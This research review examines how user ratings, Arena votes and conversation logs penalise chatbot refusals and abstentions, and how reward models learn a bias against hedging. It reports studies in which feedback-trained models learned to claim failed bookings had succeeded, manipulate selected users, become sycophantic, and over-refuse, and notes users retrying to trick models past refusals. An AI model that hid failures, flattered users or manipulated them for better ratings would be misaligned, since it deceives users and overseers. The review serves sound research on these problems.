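Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The adviser's confidence influenced how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was, which Price and Stone called the confidence heuristic.

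People can find a confident person less credible than an unconfident one once they discover an error. Tenney and colleagues tested this with two witnesses to a car accident in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but the unconfident one seemed more credible after they learned that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses. The researchers concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of being right until they see how well it matches accuracy.

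Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to reconcile these results by varying how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. In one experiment, 377 participants guessed people's weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. Better guesses improved their chance of winning $100. One group learned after each of five photographs whether the adviser had been right. When advisers were always wrong, this group rated the credibility of confident ones at 2.39 and unconfident ones at 2.98. Another group, which never learned whether the adviser was right, rated confident advisers at 3.54 and unconfident ones at 3.20, whether or not the advice was right.

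A third group could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. They bought it 1.58 times on average when the adviser was unconfident and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. An adviser who sounds sure discourages checking, so the detection rate depends on the adviser's manner as well as on the users and the task. A chatbot that learned to sound sure might likewise get fewer complaints without making fewer mistakes.

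All of these advisers gave an answer, however unsure they were. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested something closer to abstention. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then judged the advice or chose between advisers. They rated advisers lower for being "not sure", but not for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked a confident-seeming adviser adding "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people tended to follow a numerical forecast more often when it came with a confidence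 interval.

The difference between "not sure" and "60% likely" may be that the second gives people something to act on. If that carries over to chatbots, users could penalise a hedged answer much less than an abstention, though this may not hold for the preference data used in training. Hedging also cannot always replace abstention. If a chatbot had told the contraceptive user it was 60% sure the herb was safe, she would have had a reason to take it, when she needed to see a pharmacist.

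The findings may also not carry over to chatbots. Gaertig and Simmons asked about events that nobody could know in advance, whereas people mostly ask chatbots about things that somebody already knows. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) predicted that giving a range would help an expert's credibility when the uncertainty comes from chance and hurt it when the fact is knowable. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation was highly certain. A user who believes that a drug question has a definite answer may take "60%" as a sign that the chatbot didn't check properly.

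### What laboratory ratings leave out

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment received $2.94 for finishing whether or not they believed a false answer, and nothing else depended on it. Real stakes might make people value caution more. Stakes of ten cents made little difference in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, but a wrong answer to a health question can do much more harm, such as causing an unwanted pregnancy, so health questions may well be different. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people were a little more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, but about equally sceptical of the correct and the incorrect dose.

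Participants also had no use for most of the answers, because they hadn't asked the questions. This could bias the ratings in either direction, since someone who needs an answer loses more from a mistake but also loses more from a refusal, which forces her to look elsewhere. The choice of questions probably made the refusals look worse. Most people would expect a chatbot to know whether tap water is safe to drink or whether spicy food causes ulcers, so they could reasonably take "I'm unable to answer" as over-abstention. A refusal to name a safe dose for a rare combination of drugs might have seemed more sensible. But Nahar and colleagues also told participants that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI-generated text, and asked them to rate the accuracy of every answer. Ordinary users aren't prompted to check accuracy, so they would probably notice fewer errors and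 like the false answers more.

Participants in these experiments also faced no consequences from the answers they rated. Warren and colleagues' participants learned the truth one screen later, from a reliable source and with no effort, while a real user may learn it after weeks or not at all. No participants learned whether a refusal had spared them an error. An experimenter could reveal the withheld answer and whether it was right, then ask for a second rating. If people raised their ratings of refusals that had spared them an error, their dislike of abstention would be largely due to missing information. If they didn't, better information would not be enough to make their ratings a sound reward.

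Logs of real conversations avoid some of these problems, because the users ask their own questions for their own reasons. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these logs show what users say next and little of what they privately believe or later decide.

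## What do refusals cost in votes and in continued use?

In September 2025 Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, predicted that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Xing made the prediction in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an article on the website The Conversation about Kalai and colleagues' proposal to reward models for admitting uncertainty.

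Xing's evidence came from a different kind of product, the displays in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with displays that flagged a measurement as uncertain than with displays that showed confident readings, even when those readings turned out to be wrong. Xing gave no figures, and the flags appeared during bad weather or calibration, when people may have had other reasons to look less. The 30% figure is also weakly supported, because Xing drew it from Kalai and colleagues' analysis of how well training data covers various facts, which doesn't show how often users ask about the poorly covered ones.

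A direct test would require a popular chatbot to abstain that often while researchers tracked which users left. The closest substitutes are votes between rival chatbots and logs of what users do after a refusal.

### Votes between two responses

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two AI models' responses to their prompt and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand to train a classifier, which was right 88% of the time on responses held back for testing. The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers. An ethical refusal is one made on legal, moral or safety grounds. A technical refusal, the closest category to "I don't know", is one made because the model lacks the information or ability, such as live data when someone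 asks for today's gold price. A disclaimer expresses a reservation but still attempts the task.

| Response | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 31% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

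Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their responses. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' laboratory study were also least satisfied with refusals.

Arena users see two responses side by side and vote for the one they prefer. This puts a refusal at a disadvantage, because the other response is usually an actual answer. Someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal and may accept it. Arena users have also chosen to compare chatbots, so they may not react as most people would.

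The votes also don't show whether the winning answer was right. If one model declines to give the gold price and the other invents one, a user who doesn't check will probably vote for the invented price. The same vote is sensible if the second model has live data. Pasch's 13% combines both cases.

Some of the penalty for ethical refusals looks deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content, flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and refusing many of these was probably over-abstention. Refusals won 7% and lost 55% of the time on unflagged prompts, compared with 11% and 43% on flagged ones, so voters penalised refusals less when there was a better reason to refuse. But even on prompts flagged as illicit, refusals lost 34% of the time and won only 15%.

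Replacing the voters with an AI judge would reduce the vote penalty only for ethical refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, with no such gap for technical refusals.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted an economic model to Arena votes to estimate which AI models people would choose. They concluded that strict moderation by proprietary models helps weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. They projected this from votes and did not observe customers switching.

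### A natural experiment in conversation logs

Usage logs record what people did after seeing only one response. But simply comparing refused requests with answered ones is misleading, because the requests differ, and the people who make the refused ones may be less likely to continue whatever the response. A company could avoid this problem with a randomised trial, but it would have to answer some requests that its own policy requires the model to refuse.

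Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which can lead the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. In one log, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo open with the same request for a synopsis of a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance decided which users got the refusal, a difference in what they did next is due to the refusal.

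Kireyev first had an AI judge label each conversation's opening response as a refusal or not. A second program converted the prompt into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, and a moderation score measured how risky it was. Kireyev kept prompts with a score above 0.01, a low bar that still excludes most harmless requests, and recorded whether the user sent another message. Statistical models then used the prompt's meaning and score to estimate how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to write again after either response. The quantity to be estimated is

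$$\tau=E\,[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1\,].$$

Here $T=1$ marks the conversations in which the model refused. $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user writes again after a refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ is defined the same way for an answer. So $\tau$ is the change in re-engagement that refusals caused among the people who received them. In one of the nine refused cartoon requests, the user had an estimated 29% chance of writing again if the model had answered. That user left, which adds a shortfall of 0.29. The average over all the refusals, corrected using the answered requests, is a loss of 13.4 percentage points for this model.

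Users of Koala-13b wrote again 21 percentage points less often after a refusal, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the prompts. This adjustment still assumes that nothing else about a prompt, such as an unusual style, affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user writes again.

Kireyev studied 15 models in two public collections of logs. Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate, and seven of them showed a clear loss. The last column below, calculated from Kireyev's figures, gives the loss as a share of the users who would otherwise have written again.

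| Model and log | Change in re-engagement (points) | 95% confidence interval | Share of expected re-engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 42% |
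| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts only | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 29% |

The two GPT-4o rows are for the same version of the model. They differ partly because about 18% of the refused users in the first log would have written again if they had received an answer, compared with 10% in the second.

The other six combinations showed no clear effect, but for different reasons. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimate was −0.2 points, with a narrow interval. Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of those users would have written again without a refusal, so refusals could barely lower the rate. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, the interval runs from −11.5 to +1.8 points, so a large drop is still possible.

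These results give Xing's prediction limited support. If every refusal lowered re-engagement by 17.4 points, the largest estimate, a chatbot that refused 30% of requests would lose about 5 points overall, which is a real loss but far from mass abandonment. However, Kireyev measured only the message after the first response, and repeated refusals might wear out a user's patience in a way that a single one doesn't. Kireyev also cites a study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues (2020), in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. But that figure doesn't show how many customers met such a failure and stayed.

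The logs also date from 2023 to mid-2025, so they cover none of the current models, and they come from research sites that attract enthusiasts. Because Kireyev kept only prompts with some moderation risk, the estimates provide little evidence about "I don't know" in reply to a harmless factual question, which was Xing's subject. The method is also least informative about clear-cut cases, because it needs a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers similar prompts. Llama-2-13b-chat refused its risky prompts so predictably that Kireyev couldn't measure the effect of those refusals precisely.

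### Who counts as engaged

An AI judge also sorted the messages that users sent after a refusal. In 58% of the non-empty messages, users retried or rephrased the refused request, and in another 20% they tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. About 8% were complaints, compared with 1% after an answer. All of these users count as re-engaged, although most were still trying to get what the model had refused.

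The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was positive, at +8.2 points, though the interval included zero. Of the messages that followed its refusals, 41% were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced the content it had refused. A company that looked only at re-engagement might conclude that users liked these refusals.

Leaving is also a poor sign of dissatisfaction, because a user who has what she needs has no reason to write again. In the GPT-4o log of general traffic, roughly four in five of the refused users would have left even after an answer. Some would have been dissatisfied, but many would have been finished. The user with the contraceptive pill may close the window because the chatbot sent her to a pharmacist, because it correctly warned her about St John's wort, or because it wrongly told her the combination was safe, and all three count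 as the same loss.

Users can also abandon a conversation and keep using the chatbot. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, apparently the same user submitted nearly identical prompts twice in one month. The model refused one and answered the other. The user dropped the refused conversation and continued the other, so the refusal counted as a loss even though the user had made the request twice. In 77–84% of the closest-matched pairs in the three largest logs, both conversations came from the same internet address.

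Higher engagement can also be bad for the user. In experiments that Kireyev cites, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that companion apps can keep people talking after they say goodbye by sending emotionally manipulative replies.

Neither votes nor re-engagement shows whether a refusal was justified. If a model refuses to help someone plan a burglary and he abandons the plan, the refusal has worked, but the log records him only as a lost user. Kireyev's data could in principle help, because a model sometimes refused one user and answered another who sent the same prompt. The answer shows roughly what the refused user would have received, so someone could check whether it was harmful or wrong, much as they could if the company released withheld answers at random. Kireyev looked only at whether the user wrote again, and warns against optimising for engagement alone.

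### Softer refusals

How a model refuses affects how badly users react. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared several styles of denial for requests that were beyond the model's abilities or against its policy. People found brief, unexplained denials the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked denials that diverted them to something else. In Kireyev's GPT-4 Turbo log, short refusals lowered re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, though the intervals overlap. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more votes, but that length made no significant difference to votes for technical ones. Lengthening an "I don't know" may therefore help less than explaining an ethical refusal.

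In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to play a user with either a harmless or a malicious motive. One request was for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to offend people, and it looked the same in both cases. Participants then rated one of five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance or full compliance.

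Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full compliance whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came next, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Participants assigned a malicious motive reacted more negatively to correct refusals than those assigned a harmless motive did to wrong ones. Pasch's voters, by contrast, were more forgiving of refusals when a request was plainly risky. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues used requests that looked innocent, so a refusal would have seemed unreasonable to anyone judging by the wording alone. Their participants were also playing a role and may not have felt as real wrongdoers would.

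Partial compliance is popular, but it can mislead users. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never says that the model is refusing. They call the effect an illusion of compliance. That may be harmless when the request is for offensive jokes. But if the user with the contraceptive pill got a pleasant paragraph about herbs and medicines that never addressed her question, she might take it as reassurance. A flat "I don't know" would serve her better, even though it would annoy her more.

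### Better judgment or better manners?

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5 to try to improve both what its models withhold and how they withhold it. Earlier training had taught models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request was worded as an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request sounded innocent, and offered general safety guidance and a checklist of questions for suppliers.

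For each response to a safety-related prompt, one reward model scores safety $s$ and another scores helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r=h\times s.$$

A dangerous answer with a safety score of $s=0$ gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal gets little reward because its helpfulness score, $h$, is low. If a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.6. The formula doesn't include users' behaviour.

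To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old approach and one with the new. Outside reviewers judged 87% of the old-approach model's responses safe, compared with 90% for the new. They found the new-approach model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old in 30%. In automated grading, the new approach improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, which is evidence of better judgment about what to withhold. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests.

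Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from more helpful refusals. On the four-point scale for automated grading, a flat refusal scores 1 by definition, while a safe response scores 2 if it adds safety advice and 3 if it offers a suitable alternative. The new method raised the average score on malicious requests by more than a point. A model could achieve that by refusing the same requests and adding safety advice and suitable alternatives.

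One way to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of its wording is to change only the wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique that aims to make a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing what it refuses. If users rated such a model higher, they would be rewarding the wording of its refusals. That wording has plenty of room for improvement in current models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 recent models and found that most refusals were explicit and moralising, though many also offered alternatives.

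Safe-completion training also does little about cases where the model doesn't know the answer. The safety score measures whether a response breaks OpenAI's content policy, and a mistaken claim that a herb is safe may not break it. Unless the model that scores helpfulness detects the mistake, a confident wrong answer can receive a higher reward than an admission of uncertainty.

More courteous wording could still make behavioural feedback penalise abstention less. Suppose it raised the rating of abstentions from −0.3 to 0, with the other ratings as in the milder case used earlier. If users noticed 90% of errors, the threshold for answering would rise from 28% to 44%. If they noticed only half, the threshold would stay at zero even with the higher rating.

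## What happens to a model trained on these signals?

Training on feedback that rewards guessing doesn't necessarily make a model guess, because companies combine that feedback with other rewards and a reward model may learn only some of what users like. A direct test would train one chatbot on its users' reactions and an otherwise identical one without them, then compare how often each abstains and how often it should. Outside coding, where companies have trained suggestion tools on what programmers accept, no published experiment seems to have trained a system on real users' feedback and measured its abstentions.

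Meta ran an experiment with the right structure, but it measured other outcomes. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight placed on predicted love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million live prompts. Love reactions were 9.7% more frequent at a weight of 0.1 than at 0, and 28% more frequent at 0.3 than at 0.

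The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When love reactions were weighted too heavily, the model also learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Its helpfulness score fell as the weight rose, and its safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. The safety prompts were attempts to elicit harmful answers, so the lower safety score probably means the model complied more often when it should have refused. The score doesn't show whether the model said "I don't know" more or less often.

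### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

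The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, but it didn't isolate their effect.

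The live comparison tests didn't reveal the problem either, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could check their impression. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. It has since promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when live tests look good.

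This case documents agreeableness, and OpenAI reported no abstention rate for either version. A more agreeable model might abstain less, because users like getting an answer. It might also abstain more in some conversations, for instance by withdrawing a correct answer when the user doubts it. The case does show that a model can do well on ratings and in live tests while getting worse in a way its makers care about.

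### Failures the user cannot see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a case closer to abstention, though with simulated users. In one scenario, a chatbot tries to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Reporting the failure honestly resembles abstention because the chatbot withholds the confirmation the user wanted.

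A second language model played the user and tended to give the chatbot low ratings for mentioning the error. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on this feedback. The model was honest at first, but within a few rounds it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if there had been no error. A real traveller would rate the conversation before discovering the lie at the airport.

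Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can do if travellers mark down an honest admission of failure, but not how many real travellers would. Two attempted remedies had limited success. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour across the scenarios. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation.

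In a separate therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues set up only 2% of the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A chatbot might similarly learn to guess only for people who reward guessing, such as those with a high need for closure, and its average abstention rate would barely change.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the general problem mathematically. In their model, a person sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and gives feedback according to the value she expects. Ordinary training on this feedback maximises the average of

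$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Here $s$ is what happened and $O(s)$ is what the person sees of it. $B$ is the probability she assigns to each possible course of events $s'$, and $G$ is the true value of each course of events.

Suppose the user with the contraceptive pill recognises none of the chatbot's errors and believes that its confident answers are right 90% of the time. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, any confident answer seems to her to be worth 0.6 on average, so training favours answering however unsure the chatbot is. If she believes that only 70% of its answers are right, a confident answer seems to be worth −0.2, and training favours abstaining even when the chatbot is almost certain. In both cases, whether the chatbot learns to answer or abstain depends on how much she trusts it, not on how accurate it is.

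Lang and colleagues prove that a system trained this way can show two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it gets better feedback while people overestimate it more. In "overjustification", people underestimate it less, but it does less good. The theorem compares a system that gets the best feedback but isn't truly the best with one that is truly the best but doesn't get the best feedback. If events fully determine what the person sees, the first system must show at least one of the two faults relative to the second.

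The chatbot that always answers fits the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. Always abstaining counts as overjustification, because the chatbot gives up useful answers that the user would have undervalued.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. A person who sees no message can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried, so in effect she gives a hidden failure the same mark as a harmless abstention. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, the assistant does best by hiding failures.

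Lang and colleagues show that even a company that knows exactly what people believe can only sometimes correct for those beliefs. In the 90% example, the feedback shows that a confident paragraph is worth 0.6 on average. This fits the true values of 1 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but it also fits a value of 0.6 for both. A company could assume that unnoticed errors do as much harm as noticed ones, but it would still need to find out which answers were wrong.

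Lang and colleagues also tried the correction in four small simulations. Ordinary training did not produce the best behaviour in any of them. Training that took the person's beliefs into account produced it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

### How users rated conversations with Claude

If feedback depends on what users notice, they should rate harmful conversations well until they discover the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The paper used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, such as those in which a chatbot confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy or writes every message the user sends to a partner.

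All three kinds of conversation got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations where the classifier found signs that the harm had actually occurred, those in which users had adopted false beliefs were also rated above average. Those in which users had acted against their own values, or adopted judgments that weren't really theirs, were rated well below average.

Errors that users don't notice would produce this pattern. A user who comes to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that anything went wrong, and may be grateful. In a separate analysis of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that most such users still held the belief. Users who had sent a message written by Claude were more likely to learn that sending it was a mistake, and some wrote back to complain, for example, that "it wasn't me".

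But part of the pattern comes from how the classifier identified actual harm. It could detect a harmful action mainly when the user expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. It could detect an adopted belief when the user wrote something like "you've opened my eyes", the kind of remark that accompanies a thumbs-up. This problem has less effect on the higher ratings for conversations with only the potential for harm.

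Sharma and colleagues add that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different response at the same point. People who ask for validation may give high ratings whatever response they get. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked one part and disliked another. The study therefore doesn't show that users would have given Claude a worse rating for holding back.

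The study also tested whether a reward model inherits the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts designed to elicit the harmful behaviour, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each prompt. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses picked the best from increasingly large samples of these. If it had shared the bias in the raw ratings, it should have picked harmful responses more often as the samples grew, but the rate hardly changed.

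This result is relevant to abstention because the better response to these prompts might be to refuse or to direct users back to their own values. It suggests that training doesn't necessarily pass on the bias in raw user ratings, though the reward model didn't correct the behaviour either. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect. Picking the best of 32 responses is also weaker optimisation than full reinforcement learning, which can find and exploit much rarer responses.

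### From raters to reward models

Reward models show a clear bias against uncertain language, and researchers have traced some of it to the preferences in their training data. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Each dataset contains pairs of texts from which raters, mostly human, chose one and rejected the other. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They didn't favour emphatic certainty either, which was also slightly more common in rejected texts.

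The reward model's bias looked much stronger than the raters'. Zhou and colleagues had the model score differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Designers usually train such models so that the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a rater would choose one answer over the other. The gap of 5.89 would then mean that raters choose the plain answer over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The test answers were much shorter than most of the training texts, so the scores may exaggerate the difference. Even so, a slight preference among raters can apparently become a large difference in reward.

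Zhou and colleagues also found that participants chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when a chatbot opened its reply with a hedge, and relied on the reply about 90% of the time when it was a plain statement. So the reward model penalised the wording that led people to check.

These models are now old, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same bias in newer ones. They tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and one that led a major ranking. A good reward model should rank answers as OpenAI's Model Spec does, with direct right answers first and direct wrong ones last. All five instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

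Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers stated directly, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. With $p$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is

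$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the correction removes everything along the direction. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on those they had got wrong. The correction left the models' average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%.

A second test gave less consistent results. The researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, and measured whether the reward models preferred higher confidence when they had picked the right answer. The table gives the correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

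| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full correction more than doubled the correlation for the two Skywork-Qwen models and removed most of it for the two Llama models, so a company would have to tune the strength of the correction for each model. In the two models that got worse, the correction probably removed useful information about confidence along with the bias. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected rewards. Since a hedged answer is still an answer, a reward model that no longer penalises hedging may still penalise "I don't know".

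In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, used as reward models, gave the better of two responses a higher score. They supplied each of 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with a set of legal passages. They removed the passage containing the answer from half of the sets, so the right response to those questions was to abstain.

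Ministral-8B picked the better response 59% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Training it on similar legal examples raised this only to 62%, partly because abstentions are usually much shorter than answers and the model could learn to judge by length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and added examples from other subjects, it reached 85%. These figures cover abstentions as well as answers that were incomplete, incorrect or unsupported by the passages.

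Reward models can learn to value correct abstention if their training data identifies it. Franzone and colleagues could identify it because they knew which passages they had removed, which is information a thumbs-up doesn't contain. It remains unclear how much a chatbot trained on these rewards would improve, because AI judges labelled the responses and the researchers tested only whether the reward models chose well between existing responses.

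### How much of the bias reaches the model

Abstention tended to improve with preference training in one test, although the evidence on reward models suggests that such training should make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. The model first learned to imitate good responses, then was trained on preferences between responses. Its ability to recognise when to abstain tended to improve through both stages across most kinds of unanswerable question. The main exception was questions that lacked necessary information.

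Abstention then got worse in the third stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct. That reward doesn't involve users, but like tests that give no credit for "I don't know", it can't reward an abstention, which can't match the correct answer. So removing user feedback from training wouldn't by itself protect abstention. But the improvement in the second stage doesn't show that training on ratings from a product's users would be harmless, because Tülu 3's preference data came largely from an AI judge comparing responses.

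Users' reactions may also be too noisy to teach a model much. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as praise, corrections and rephrased requests. They trained two small models to favour responses that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. Vicuna-7b, trained on data from one collection of conversations, scored the same as before on a set of short questions (6.09 out of 10), but its score on a harder set fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral-7b, trained on data from another collection, improved on both.

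The program that detected the feedback was one source of noise. When Liu and colleagues checked it against full conversations they had labelled by hand, it correctly distinguished praise, criticism and neither only 55% of the time. Such noise slows learning, but random errors cancel out over enough conversations, whereas a consistent preference for answers over abstentions does not.

Liu and colleagues also found that refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before criticism as before praise. This counts against the idea that refusals cause much of users' criticism. However, in one of the two collections, fewer than 1% of the 1,000 responses in each group were refusals, so the comparison there rests on fewer than ten refusals per group. Follow-up messages also exclude users who leave after a refusal, which Kireyev's study suggests is a common reaction.

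The same conversations contained feedback that would teach a model to refuse less, even when refusal is justified. The prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising models for complying with improper requests.

Feedback that barely changes a model's overall habits may still change its answers to particular questions. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards a falsehood the model made up. In multiple-choice questions about the same facts, the model became less likely to choose "None of the above", the option for abstaining. It generally still recalled the falsehoods as training continued. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a standard safeguard, reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on average.

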